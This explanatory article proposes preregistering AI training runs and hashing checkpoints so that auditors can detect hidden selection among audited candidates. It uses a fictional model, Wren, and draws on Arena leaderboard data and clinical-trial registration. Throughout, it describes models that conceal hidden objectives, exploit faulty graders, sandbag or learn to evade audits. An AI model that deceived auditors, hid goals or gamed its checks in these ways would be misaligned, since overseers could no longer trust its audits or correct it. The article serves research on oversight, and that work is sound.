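# Preregistering AI training plans and committing to checkpoints before an audit

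## How a model reaches its audit, and where candidates drop out

Preregistration of AI training is a proposed practice in which a company states, before it trains a model, how many versions it will train and how it will test them for safety. The company then commits to each version with a cryptographic fingerprint, so that outsiders can compare the full list with the version it releases. The idea comes largely from medicine, where researchers register a clinical trial before anyone knows its result. It responds to a weakness in the evidence developers offer about their models: a developer can train many versions, test them all in private, and show outsiders one that passed.

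A fictional developer, Larkfield, and its model, Wren, illustrate where the versions come from. Wren consists of billions of numbers, called weights, which training gradually adjusts. A training run is one continuous process of adjusting them, from a stated starting point and with stated data and settings. Larkfield's first run is pretraining, in which Wren learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. This takes months and a great deal of money, so Larkfield does it only once. Partway through, Wren's errors suddenly increase, so the engineers restart from the last good checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved at one moment of training. Pretraining produces a single base model.

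Developers make more versions of a model in post-training, the stage that turns the base model into a usable assistant, because each attempt costs far less. Larkfield first trains the base model on examples of good answers. It tries three mixtures of examples and trains on each twice, using a different random seed (a number that determines the order of the data and other random choices) each time, for a total of six runs. Four of the resulting models are worse at coding, so Larkfield drops them.

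The other two go on to reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and an automatic grader rewards success. Larkfield saves ten checkpoints from each run. In the second run, the engineers discover that a faulty grader has been rewarding cheating. They fix the grader and resume training from the run's fourth checkpoint. A new line of training that starts from an earlier run's checkpoint is called a branch. This one produces six more checkpoints, and Larkfield abandons the original line.

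Larkfield then audits the last five checkpoints of the first run and the last five of the branch, and all ten show signs of a hidden goal. The engineers change something, start two further branches from halfway points, and audit the five new checkpoints on each. Nine of these ten also fail. Larkfield releases the one that passes, with a report of a clean audit. By now reinforcement learning alone has produced 36 checkpoints. All of them are candidates, meaning checkpoints Larkfield could have chosen to release or submit for audit. Larkfield audited 20 of them but mentioned only one in its report.

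Real post-training has the same elements, as far as developers describe it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, explains that the company takes "snapshots" at various points in training and keeps a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, but it does not give the number of snapshots. During reinforcement learning, some practice environments accidentally rewarded the model for guessing login credentials, and Anthropic removed those environments from future runs. Most of the tests used final snapshots, and one outside partner tested both a near-final snapshot and the final one. Anthropic discloses that its analysis of the model's internal activity drew entirely on an early snapshot, so those findings concern a different candidate from the one it released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found no meaningful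 difference in the training section of the next card.

### What the reviewer sees

An interpretability audit examines a model's internal workings for signs of hidden goals, deception or other unsafe properties. Auditors have to investigate to find these signs, because they can't simply read them off the weights. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an exercise in which researchers trained a model to please an automated grader by exploiting the grader's errors, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing this. Some used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into features that people can interpret, and searched for features that were active when the model behaved oddly. Three teams found the hidden objective, but the fourth, which had no access to the training data, did not.

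A model is unsound if it has the unsafe property the audit looks for, and sound otherwise. A clean result is an audit that finds no sign of the property, and a false pass is a clean result for an unsound model. The fourth team in the exercise came close to a false pass, although its members knew there was something to find. Anthropic could grade the teams only because it had planted the flaw. With an ordinary model, nobody knows whether there is a flaw, so a false pass can't be distinguished from a clean result for a sound model.

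Whether an audit result counts as "clean" also depends on the threshold someone chooses. Anthropic's more recent audits use an AI investigator with interpretability tools, and a judge that scores each transcript from 1 to 10. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or higher for evaluation awareness, meaning here that the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this affect what it did. The figure for Mythos 5.1 was 35%. A developer who chooses the threshold after seeing the scores has one more way to reach a clean result.

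Even if Larkfield's threshold is fair and its report on Wren is accurate, the reviewer cannot tell whether the clean result came on the first attempt or the twentieth, because Wren's weights contain no trace of earlier candidates. This makes hidden selection possible, which means choosing among candidates by their audit results without telling outside reviewers how many there were.

Evaluators can learn only so much by asking the developer. *Total research transparency would be nice*, a Planned Obsolescence post by an employee of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes collecting information from companies for a public report on the risk of losing control of AI. The evaluators had to tie every question to misalignment risk in advance, and they could not ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and the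 companies could redact what they had shared. An evaluator under those terms might get an answer about discarded candidates, but only by thinking to ask about them.

Outsiders also have to distinguish hidden selection from the ordinary dropping of models. Larkfield discarded four models for weak coding, which is little evidence about their safety. Real developers shelve models too. According to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company's August 2026 risk report covers an internal model broadly similar to Mythos 5 that Anthropic did not expect to deploy widely. Outsiders need some record of why each candidate was dropped, because a bare list of absent models would make routine engineering look suspicious.

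### Three responses to a bad result

What the engineers changed between the tenth audit and the eleventh matters a great deal, and here Larkfield had three options.

A developer could train directly against the audit signal by adding a penalty to the training objective whenever the audit's tools detect a hidden goal. But the easiest way for training to remove the penalty may be to hide the goal. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, gives a simple example. A developer's training ideas produce a sound model one time in ten. Its test passes 90% of sound models and fails 90% of unsound ones, but a tiny change to the weights is enough to make an unsound model pass. Training against this test would probably leave the chance of a sound model at about 10%, because the flaw would remain but the test would no longer detect it. The essay offers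 this as an intuition about how training behaves, not a proof.

A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, objects to the sharp line between signals for training and signals for testing. It argues that nearly every training objective already correlates somewhat with good behaviour, so developers have to decide which signals to train on and which to reserve for measurement. That seems right, but a reviewer then also needs to ask whether the developer kept the reserved signals out of training. Planned Obsolescence notes that several companies have reported accidentally training on their models' chain of thought, the written reasoning that many safety checks rely on.

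Larkfield could instead repair the cause and retrain. Anthropic's essay *Putting up Bumpers* recommends auditing a model at several points in fine-tuning, tracing any warning sign to its source, which may be just one badly designed reward, then rewinding as far as necessary and trying again. In a limited early example, tests of partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 found signs of cheating on coding tasks, which Anthropic partially mitigated by adjusting its fine-tuning. Repair is plainly better than concealment, but the essay concedes that each round selects slightly for models that evade the audits, because the process stops only when a model passes. It suggests that a developer with excellent and varied audits might repeat the process thousands of times without much harm, but that with two or three audits and bad luck, a handful of rounds could be enough to produce a dangerous model that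 evades them. Both figures are guesses, and little is known about the true one.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, raises the same worry from outside the companies in *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026). It points out that each repair can be reasonable while the whole series amounts to an optimisation process. If a developer keeps responding to alarming reasoning by training on examples of nicer-looking reasoning, the result eventually becomes hard to distinguish from training against the alarming reasoning directly. Repair can therefore turn into the first response without anyone deciding that it should. Anthropic appears to take the risk seriously, since its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview has a section on contamination and "Goodharting", the tendency of a measure to lose its value once people optimise for it.

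The remaining option is to discard the candidate and try another. In the simple case above, this works much better than training against the test. If the developer discards every model that fails and draws a new one at random, a model that passes has a 50% chance of being sound, compared with 10% before the test. Under these assumptions, that chance is the same no matter how many models failed first.

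But that conclusion holds only if the attempts are independent and everyone knows the success rate. A commenter on the essay doubts that the attempts are independent, and expects either that alignment is fairly easy and many ideas work, or that it is hard and almost none do. If so, Larkfield's nineteen failures suggest that alignment is hard and that its one success is a false pass. A reviewer who hears only about the success will overrate Larkfield's methods. Wren's candidates are not independent either, because neighbouring checkpoints of one run share nearly all their training.

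If the developer discards candidates that fail the audit, the number of failed candidates is evidence of how often its methods produce sound models. Where Larkfield repaired and retrained instead, the number shows how many times its engineers used audit results to guide changes before the audit stopped finding problems. If they trained against the audit signal, the reviewer wants to know for how many rounds, though a single round may already have made the test unreliable. The record has to include what the developer did after each bad result, because a total alone would not distinguish these cases.

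### Declare, commit, audit, reconcile

The proposal would produce such a record in four steps. Before post-training begins, Larkfield files a registration, which is a dated statement of the planned runs, checkpoints, audits and decision rules. The registration is either public or held in escrow by a trusted party. For Wren, it might list two reinforcement-learning runs of ten checkpoints each, an audit of the last five checkpoints in each run, and the score that counts as clean. The faulty grader would have disrupted that plan within weeks, so the scheme allows amendments, which are dated and explained changes that leave the earlier version readable.

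Companies' existing promises provide only a thin basis for this step. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025) recounts that sixteen companies voluntarily agreed at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit to assess risks before and during training "as appropriate", and to share with trusted actors the details that they could not publish. These commitments fall well short of declaring a list of planned candidates. Post-training often goes wrong in unexpected ways, so it is hard to say how much a developer can usefully fix in advance. It is also hard to say whether the developer will keep to the plan once results come in.

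Larkfield then commits to each checkpoint as it saves it. A commitment is a short value, usually a hash, that fixes the content of a file without revealing it. Anyone who later receives the file can recompute the hash, which will not match if Larkfield has altered even one weight. Larkfield can publish the 36 hashes without revealing anything about how Wren works, but the list must be kept where Larkfield cannot quietly remove an entry. A hash also doesn't show where a file came from, so a reviewer needs some way to check that the checkpoint came from the declared run.

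In the audit step, Larkfield or an outside auditor applies the declared tests to the declared checkpoints and records every result, including the nineteen bad ones. This differs from present practice mainly in the recording. *Safety cases we can check together*, a short proposal on the forum LessWrong, would have developers run their published safety tests inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that can certify which program ran on which inputs. The aim is to show that the transcript is complete and that the tested system is the one in use. Even a perfect transcript would not settle how much confidence one clean result deserves after nineteen bad ones.

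Finally, reviewers compare the record with the release. They check that the hash of the released Wren appears in the list, that each declared candidate has a result or an explanation, and that the amendments account for every departure from the plan. They would find the nineteen failures at once, but they could not find a run that Larkfield never declared this way, because it would leave no gap in the list. Hashes cannot establish completeness, meaning that a declaration includes every run, branch and checkpoint it should. Showing completeness requires other evidence and some reason for the developer to cooperate.

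The proposal takes registration from medicine and psychology, commitments from cryptography, and audits from interpretability research. Some related ideas combine two or three of these. Dreben, for instance, would have developers preregister privacy tests of AI models, as is done for drug trials, because a developer that reports a clean result without a prior commitment hasn't bound itself to anything. As of December 2026, no developer is known to have adopted all four steps together. Developers do audit intermediate checkpoints and, as Apollo Research confirms, already carry out parts of a training-run assessment internally, but third-party assessments are still only planned. The commitment step is further off. According to *Safety cases we can check together*, frontier models don't even have a published hash that would let a user confirm that "Model 4.5" is the same model from one day to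 the next.

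## What a clean audit is worth when failed candidates are hidden

The reviewer of Wren sees one clean result and does not know that nineteen failures came before it. How much those failures should change the reviewer's mind depends on what kinds of errors the audit makes and how much anyone knows about Larkfield's methods.

Suppose that every candidate is unsound. Let b be the false-pass rate, meaning the chance that the audit passes an unsound candidate. Each candidate then fails with probability 1 − b. If the audit's errors are independent from one candidate to the next, all k candidates fail with probability (1 − b)^k, so the chance that at least one passes is:

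1 − (1 − b)^k

With b at 10%, one candidate has a 10% chance of passing. Ten candidates have a 65% chance of producing at least one pass, and Larkfield's twenty have an 88% chance. A developer with no sound candidates would probably still get a clean report to publish. Developers can offset a better audit by testing more candidates. If b is 1%, ten candidates produce at least one false pass 10% of the time, but a hundred do so 63% of the time. Reviewers could demand a stricter pass rule for a larger pool, but only if they knew its size.

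This calculation gives the chance that a developer who can't make a sound model will get a pass anyway. A reviewer with a clean report needs to know the chance that the model that passed is sound, which also depends on how many sound candidates the developer produces.

### Redrawing when the success rate is known

The Alignment Forum essay mentioned earlier assumes that one candidate in ten is sound and that the test correctly classifies 90% of sound candidates and 90% of unsound ones. Out of 100 candidates, 10 are sound, and 9 of those pass. The other 90 are unsound, and 9 of those pass too. Half of the 18 passing candidates are therefore sound, which gives the 50% figure.

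Earlier failures don't affect the figure, because each candidate is a fresh draw from the same pool. This is compatible with the formula above. If a developer kept drawing, an unsound candidate would almost certainly pass eventually, but so would a sound one. The developer stops at the first pass, and with these numbers that candidate is equally likely to be sound or unsound.

The essay compares this to looking for a French speaker to give a million pounds to. If you stop strangers and ask them to translate a sentence, the first to succeed probably speaks French, however many failed before. If you put the sentence on a poster along with the offer, people will look up the translation, and the test stops working. The simplest kind of hidden selection resembles stopping strangers.

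The essay's figures are generous, as its author concedes. If only 1% of candidates are sound, and sound candidates are twice as likely to pass as unsound ones, a pass raises the chance of soundness to about 2%. Even then, a reviewer who knew the success rate and knew that the draws were independent would learn nothing more about the candidate's soundness from a declared count of earlier failures.

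### When nobody knows the success rate

In practice, no one knows what share of a developer's candidates are sound, and failed audits are some of the best evidence of that share. Suppose a developer's training process is equally likely to be good, with 90% of its candidates sound, or poor, with 10% sound. The audit is the same as before.

Under the good process, the probability that a candidate is sound and passes is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the probability that it is unsound and passes is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. So 82% of candidates pass, and 98.8% of those (0.81/0.82) are sound. Under the poor process, the two probabilities are 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so 18% of candidates pass and half of those are sound.

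If the developer passes on the first try, the chance that its model is sound is (0.81 + 0.09)/(0.82 + 0.18) = 90%.

Now suppose the model passes after four earlier candidates failed. The good process fails an audit 18% of the time, so it produces four failures and then a pass with probability 0.18^4 × 0.82 = 0.0009. The poor process produces the same sequence with probability 0.82^4 × 0.18 = 0.0814, which is about 95 times as likely. The chance that the process is good drops from 50% to about 1%, so the chance that the model is sound is 0.01 × 0.988 + 0.99 × 0.5, or about 51%.

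Finally, suppose the developer retries until it succeeds and hides the number of attempts. Either process will eventually get a pass, so the clean report gives no information about which process produced it. The reviewer still has even odds between the two, so the chance of a sound model is 0.5 × 0.988 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 74%.

| What the reviewer knows | Chance that the process is good | Chance that the model is sound |
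|---|---|---|
| Passed on the first try | 82% | 90% |
| Passed after one failure | 50% | 74% |
| Passed after two failures | 18% | 59% |
| Passed after four failures | 1% | 51% |
| Passed eventually, count hidden | 50% | 74% |

A reviewer who assumes the developer passed on the first try, when failed candidates may have been hidden, will be 90% confident when the right figure is 74%. A reviewer who knows that the developer retries in secret can use 74% and will be right on average, but will apply the same figure to a developer that passed on the first try and to one that failed four times before passing. That figure is 16 percentage points too low for the first developer and 23 too high for the second.

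Knowing even a rough limit on the number of attempts helps reviewers. If they knew only that the developer would give up after five candidates, a pass would be worth 80%, because a poor process often fails five times in a row, leaving the developer with no pass to report.

These results depend on how often a poor process produces a sound model. The chance that a passing model is sound settles near 50% after many failures only because the example assumes that even a poor process makes one sound model in ten. If it makes one in a hundred, the chance is 88% for a model that passes on the first try, 54% when the number of failures is hidden, and about 9% after four failures. Reviewers lose more from a hidden count when they know less about the developer's methods.

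The debate over the essay reached a similar conclusion without calculations. A commenter pointed out that all of a developer's training ideas come from the same people, working with the same data and the same understanding of the problem, so each recorded failure should lower everyone's estimate of the rest. The essay's author accepted this doubt about independence, but added that testing would still help if alignment turned out to be easy, because some ideas would fail even then. They still disagree about whether redrawing beats training against the test. The commenter denies that it always does, even when a tiny change to the weights would let an unsound model pass, because training on the test may produce enough extra sound models to make up for damaging it. The calculations above don't settle that dispute, and affect only what an outsider should infer from a success.

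### When the engineers learn from failures

The analysis so far assumes that each failed candidate is discarded without influencing the next. But Larkfield's engineers read the audit reports before deciding what to change. The reports can show them what the audit overlooks, or their changes can fit the training process to those gaps.

Suppose feedback of this kind raises the false-pass rate in the essay's example from 10% to 50%. Of 100 candidates, 9 sound ones still pass, but so do 45 unsound ones. The chance that a passing model is sound falls from 50% to 9/54, or 17%. If the false-pass rate reached 90%, sound and unsound candidates would pass at the same rate, so the chance would return to the initial 10% and the audit would be worthless. According to the essay, this is the expected result of training directly against the test.

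Real development falls somewhere between these extremes. The essay acknowledges that engineers don't redraw at random, since they use earlier scores to choose what to try next and usually aim for the best score they can get. It argues that ordinary machine learning works this way too, yet models overfit much less to validation data than to training data. This is somewhat reassuring, although a model with a hidden goal may be a harder case than an image classifier. The rise to 50% is only an illustration, and we would need experiments to measure the true effect of a round of feedback on b.

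There is also a good reason to accept some of this damage. An audit that never led anyone to change anything would have little use, and retraining after a bad result is often the right thing to do. The reply to the essay sets out the trade-off using odds:

odds of soundness after a pass = (pass rate of sound candidates ÷ pass rate of unsound candidates) × odds of soundness before the audit

Feedback tends to reduce the first factor, because unsound candidates pass more often. A real repair increases the second, because more of the candidates are sound. In the example where b rises to 50%, a repair that also raised the share of sound candidates from 10% to 50% would make a pass worth 64%, compared with 50% from blind redrawing. If the repair leaves fewer than about 36% of candidates sound, the developer would have done better to discard the failures and redraw without learning from them.

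The engineers' changes give a clue to which factor moved. Fixing a grader that rewarded cheating removes a cause of unsoundness and reveals little about the audit's blind spots. Repeatedly rewriting the training data until one interpretability tool stops raising an alarm could leave the cause in place. The reply adds that a developer with a good test and many attempts should use them to learn which training methods to abandon, since this gains more than waiting for a lucky draw. A developer that follows this advice will have a better model but a long list of failures, so reviewers who counted failures without reading the explanations would penalise it for good practice.

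### Checkpoints that resemble each other

Neighbouring checkpoints from one run are far from independent. How this affects the value of a clean audit depends on whether the checkpoints share flaws, the audit makes the same mistakes about them, or both.

If the audit has a blind spot, it may make the same mistake on every checkpoint of a run. Five nearly identical checkpoints then give a developer little more chance of a false pass than one would. If b is 10%, the chance of at least one false pass stays near 10%, compared with 41% for five independent candidates. In that case, counting checkpoints overstates the amount of selection, and counting separate runs and branches would be a better guide.

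In Wren's record, by contrast, the checkpoint that passed came from a branch of five, and the other four failed. Suppose the five are so alike that they are either all sound or all unsound, with a 10% chance of being sound, but that the audit's errors are independent. A sound branch would produce this pattern with probability 0.1^4 × 0.9 = 0.00009, and an unsound branch with probability 0.9^4 × 0.1 = 0.066. Weighting these by the prior chances of 10% and 90% gives a chance of about 1 in 6,600 that the released Wren is sound.

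That is an extreme assumption, and the true figure for real checkpoints must lie between 1 in 6,600 and the 50% for independent draws. Because that range is so wide, a reviewer needs to know where each failed candidate came from. Four failures on the same branch are direct evidence against the model being released, while nineteen failures scattered across unrelated runs are evidence about the developer's methods in general.

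### Selection in practice

Medical researchers have a long history of leaving bad trial results unpublished, and similar cases are beginning to appear in machine learning. The case closest to Larkfield's conduct involves companies that train frontier models.

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard on which people type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores. For *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues sampled these contests from January to March 2025 and counted the models that companies were testing under false names. Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4, or 43 counting the vision leaderboard. Google had 10. A company could compare its variants' scores in private, and only the released model's score became public.

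To see how much choosing the best of several variants might help, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The researchers also simulated the gain from testing many variants, but the paper reports inconsistent results. In one place ten variants add about 100 points, and in another twenty add about 50.

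Arena, which runs the leaderboard, disputes the size of the effect. It replied that the simulation drew scores from bell curves whose width the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. In Arena's own simulation, the advantage was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and it shrank towards zero as new votes arrived. Arena also noted, correctly, that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, but a developer that picks the higher of two such scores is still choosing based on noise.

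*Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from the organisers, points out that choosing among variants can mean finding one that really is better, which a benchmark ought to help with, or finding one that got lucky. The two larger models may well have differed in quality, while the two identical copies could differ only by luck. Similarly, discarding candidates after a safety audit can leave a model that really is safer, which a reviewer would welcome, or one that passed by luck.

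To account for luck, Arena will treat a released model's score as "provisional" until it has 2,000 new votes if the company tests more than ten variants in parallel. The equivalent for a safety audit would be a new audit of the released model by people who took no part in choosing it. This would help if the first audit was wrong by chance. But a second audit with the same tools may miss the same flaw for the same reason, whereas the errors of new voters average out.

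Simon Willison, who writes a blog about software and AI, thought that Arena's first response avoided the main issue. The organisers had stressed that they publish a score only for the model a company releases. Willison objected that this still lets companies pick the winner and withdraw the rest, and that it hides a valuable signal about how good those companies are at building useful models. In the two-process example, too, an auditor would need to see the hidden failures to tell a good process from a poor one.

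Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose this in the paper. Arena was defending its own product. It says its testing policy has been public since March 2024 and is open to every company, but it doesn't deny that companies test many variants privately. Singh and colleagues want Arena to publish every score permanently and to set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time.

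Two other studies show how selection works on small models, though neither found anyone doing it in practice. In *D-Hacking*, Black, Gillis and Hall (2024) trained four types of model to treat men and women equally. They then measured each model's disparity, the difference in how often it gave the two groups a favourable prediction, and repeated this with ten random divisions of the data into training and test sets. On Boston mortgage data, logistic regression was the least fair type, with an average disparity of 20.08% against 9% to 11% for the others. On its best division, however, its disparity was 6.74%, lower than that of the other three types on the same division. Its accuracy there was slightly above its average, so a reviewer would have had no reason to be suspicious.

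A company that reported only that division would be telling the truth about a test it ran. If it happened to try that division first, it might not know it had done anything wrong. Black and colleagues recommend that developers document every analysis and preregister their fairness tests, which is close to what registering AI training would require for safety audits.

In *X Hacking*, Sharma, Redyuk and colleagues (2024) studied choosing models by their explanations, which is closer to an interpretability audit. They used SHAP values, a common measure of how much each input contributes to a model's predictions. For each of 23 datasets, they trained a standard model and noted its most important input. They then had off-the-shelf software search for alternative models for an hour, and checked in how many of the more accurate ones that input dropped out of the top three. It did so in none of them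 for about a third of the datasets, and in nearly all of them for roughly another third. On heart-disease data, some more accurate models even reversed the apparent effect of a patient's height.

An analyst could therefore search for a model with a convenient explanation and present it as the natural choice, without tampering with the model or the explanation method. Sharma and colleagues say they have no evidence of this "in the wild". They suggest that a suspicious reviewer could run a similar search to see whether the reported explanation is unusual. That is practical for a model that trains in under two minutes, but no outside reviewer could do it for Wren, so reviewers would have to rely on the developer's own record.

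Luck affects the results of small tests more. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) describes an evaluation on 36 samples whose ranking changed when he extended it to 500, and says the field's published results come from the small fraction of runs that worked. None of these examples involves a developer hiding failed safety audits, but they show that companies will test dozens of variants in private when the rules allow it, and that choosing among honest results can mislead.

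### How often audits miss a planted flaw

The calculations so far use 10% for b to keep the arithmetic easy. Measured values of b come from exercises in which researchers plant a flaw and see whether auditors find it.

In the auditing game described earlier, Anthropic planted one hidden objective, and three of four teams found it. The teams had very different access, so this result shouldn't be read as a false-pass rate of 25%. The three that succeeded had training data and needed between 1.5 and 31 hours of researchers' time. The fourth could only chat with the model, and failed after more than 70 hours. Even for teams with training data, three successes are weak evidence of a low miss rate. If such teams missed the flaw 63% of the time, three in a row would still find it about one time in twenty.

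The game was also easier than a real audit in one respect, because the training data included documents that spelled out the errors the model had learned to exploit. All three successful teams solved the game by finding these documents. There would be no such documents if a goal had emerged gradually from ordinary training. On the other hand, the model was trained to conceal its goal, which may have made it harder to audit than a model in a real audit.

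Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) provide many more measurements in *AuditBench*. They gave each of 56 copies of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests, and then trained the copies not to confess. An AI agent investigated each copy 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any of them was right.

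With only ordinary chat, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of investigations. The best tool, which used a second AI model to write varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Success also depended heavily on how the target was trained. It averaged 22.2% across all tools on the hardest models, which had learned their behaviour from example conversations and then received the stronger of two kinds of training against confession. Interpretability audits rely mainly on tools that read or alter a model's internal activity. These tools helped with some models but did worse overall than the best tools that only exchange text with the model.

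Audit results change quickly as tools improve. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a method that pushes a model's internal activity towards honesty while an agent questions it. With this method, the agent found 83% to 91% of the hidden behaviours in AuditBench models that had learned them from synthetic documents, compared with 42% to 44% without it. These models were the easier ones to audit in the original AuditBench study.

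The table shows what would follow if each audit missed a share b of behaviours. The last column uses the essay's assumptions that 10% of candidates are sound and that 90% of those pass.

| Audit | b | Chance that at least one of five unsound candidates passes | Chance that a model that passes is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| The essay's assumption | 10% | 41% | 50% |
| Newer steering method, easier models | 9–17% | 38–61% | 37–53% |
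| Best AuditBench tool, all models | 42% | 93% | 19% |
| Ordinary chat, all models | 64.5% | 99% | 13% |
| Average of all tools, hardest models | 78% | over 99.9% | 11% |

In the bottom row, the audit misses most flaws, so a clean result is nearly worthless even if the developer audited only one candidate and hid nothing. The number of attempts matters much more when the audit is better.

The AuditBench figures are only a loose substitute for b. The agent had ten guesses to name a hidden behaviour it knew was there, which is easier than a real audit, where the auditor has to decide whether there is anything to report. But the scoring was also stricter. When a model grew more enthusiastic over a conversation, agents mistook this for sycophancy, and this counted as a miss. A real auditor who reported sycophancy would be unlikely to give the model a clean result. The agent was also a small model,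 Claude Haiku 4.5, and a stronger investigator might find more.

Since all 56 models in AuditBench have a planted behaviour, it can't show how often a sound model passes, which the calculation also requires. An audit that flagged every model would have a false-pass rate of zero but would be useless. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) included harmless models in a game about sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. In a trial round, auditors spent 40 hours on five models and correctly gave the three harmless ones low probabilities of sandbagging, from 15% to 30%. But three models are a tiny sample, and according to the paper, these had no odd behaviours to distract the auditors.

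b may not have a single value. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), researchers planted biases in models for clinical use and had an AI agent look for them. The agent found racial bias most often, then gender bias, then age bias. When it only chatted with the models, it succeeded much more often if a model's reasoning tended to mention the bias (a correlation of 0.79). A developer that kept whichever candidate passed such an audit would therefore tend to pick models whose reasoning rarely mentions their biases, whether or not they have fewer.

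*Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that auditing games rely on behaviours that researchers implant with narrow training, and that it is unclear whether a tool's success carries over to behaviours that arise naturally. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that narrow training leaves traces that make planted flaws easier to find. If so, the false-pass rates for natural flaws are higher than those in the table.

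Audits of the same model can also disagree. In one group of AuditBench models, the agent with ordinary chat detected a hidden bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts. When it could also use sparse autoencoders, it succeeded in 8 of 16. After a bad result from the second audit, a developer could run it again instead of training another candidate. If the attempts were independent, three of them would give the developer an 88% chance of at least one clean result. This selection would stay hidden if the developer declared every checkpoint but not every audit.

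## Clinical trial registration and how often its rules are broken

Medicine has dealt with selective reporting of trial results for decades. In 2004 the drug company GlaxoSmithKline settled a $2.5 million lawsuit over trial results it had suppressed, which linked its antidepressant Paxil to suicidal thoughts in children. Merck and Pfizer then faced criticism for withholding results that linked painkillers such as Vioxx to heart disease, as Sim and Detmer (2005) recount in *Beyond Trial Registration*. Doctors who read the published trials of these drugs could not know that other results existed.

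Trial registration was the main response. Journals and governments have required it for about twenty years, so researchers have had time to measure how often people break the rules.

### What a registration fixes

A registration is an entry in a public database such as ClinicalTrials.gov, which the US government opened in 2000. The entry gives the trial's purpose and design, who may take part, how many participants the researchers plan to enrol, and when they expect to start and finish. Its most important field is the primary outcome, which states what the researchers will measure to judge the treatment and when they will measure it. "Deaths from heart disease within five years of the first dose" would be a usable primary outcome. The entry also lists secondary outcomes, which matter less in judging the treatment.

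Researchers have to name the primary outcome in advance because a trial that measures many outcomes has many chances to succeed by luck. By convention, a result is statistically significant if a useless treatment would produce a result at least that strong less than 5% of the time. If a trial measured twelve unrelated outcomes, a useless treatment would have a 46% chance of a significant result on at least one. The same arithmetic gives a developer with twelve unsound candidates a good chance of a false pass. Similarly, fixing the number of participants in advance stops researchers from enrolling people until the result looks good.

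The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) announced in 2004 that its members' journals would publish only registered trials, and from 2005 researchers had to register before enrolling the first participant. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 (FDAAA) legally requires many trials to be registered within 21 days after the first participant enrols. Whoever is responsible for the trial, usually the sponsor, must also post results within a year of the last measurement of the primary outcome, with a few exceptions.

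The Final Rule, a regulation in force since January 2017, specifies which trials the law covers and what the posted results must contain, including harmful side effects. It covers most later-stage trials of drugs and medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates, but exempts phase 1 trials, the small early studies that mainly test safety. Researchers must report what they planned and what they found, but these duties don't limit how they design or run a trial, as Mondaq's *FDA Sends Notices to More Than 2,200 Sponsors Regarding Unpublished Clinical Trial* points out.

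Researchers may amend an entry at any time, but ClinicalTrials.gov keeps the earlier versions in a public archive, so a reviewer can look up the outcomes as they stood before the trial began. Under CONSORT, a set of guidelines on reporting trials that hundreds of journals endorse, researchers may change the outcomes, but the published article should list the changes and give the reasons.

### Missing, late and vague registrations

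Mathieu and colleagues (2009), in *Comparison of registered and published primary outcomes in randomized controlled trials*, tested how well the journals' rule was working after three years. They looked for the registrations of 323 cardiology, rheumatology and gastroenterology trials from leading journals, all indexed in 2008. Only 147 (46%) were adequately registered, meaning that they were registered before the trial ended and the entry clearly stated a primary outcome. This standard was lenient, because the journals had asked for registration before the trial began.

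Of the rest, 89 trials (28%) were not registered. Another 45 (14%) were registered only after the trial ended, when the researchers could already have seen which outcome looked best. In 39 (12%), the registered primary outcome was missing or unclear, and 3 trials had both problems.

Published trials with no registration seem to have become rare. *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome* (2019) examined 559 published trials and found only 4 unregistered. But 92 (16%) had registered after completion, and 74 (13%) had no clear primary outcome, much the same as a decade earlier. The comparison is rough because the two studies chose their trials differently. Still, a journal editor can easily see whether a manuscript has a registration number, while checking the date and wording of the entry takes more work.

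Late registration is also common at universities. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* (2025) covers 1,091 trials that finished between 2014 and 2017. Only 64% of them were registered in advance.

Vague entries cause a different problem, because no one can tell whether the researchers kept to their plan. A researcher who registers "improvement in heart health", for example, can later report whichever measure of heart health improved. *Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors' (ICMJE) prospective registration*, a 2018 study of how well researchers followed the journals' rule, found that 13% of 413 trials had registered an outcome too vaguely to compare with the published one.

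### Changed outcomes that nobody checked

Researchers who register a trial clearly and on time can still report outcomes that differ from the registered ones. In Mathieu and colleagues' sample, this happened in 46 of the 147 adequately registered trials (31%). The team could work out the effect of the change in 23 of these, and in 19 of the 23 it favoured a statistically significant result.

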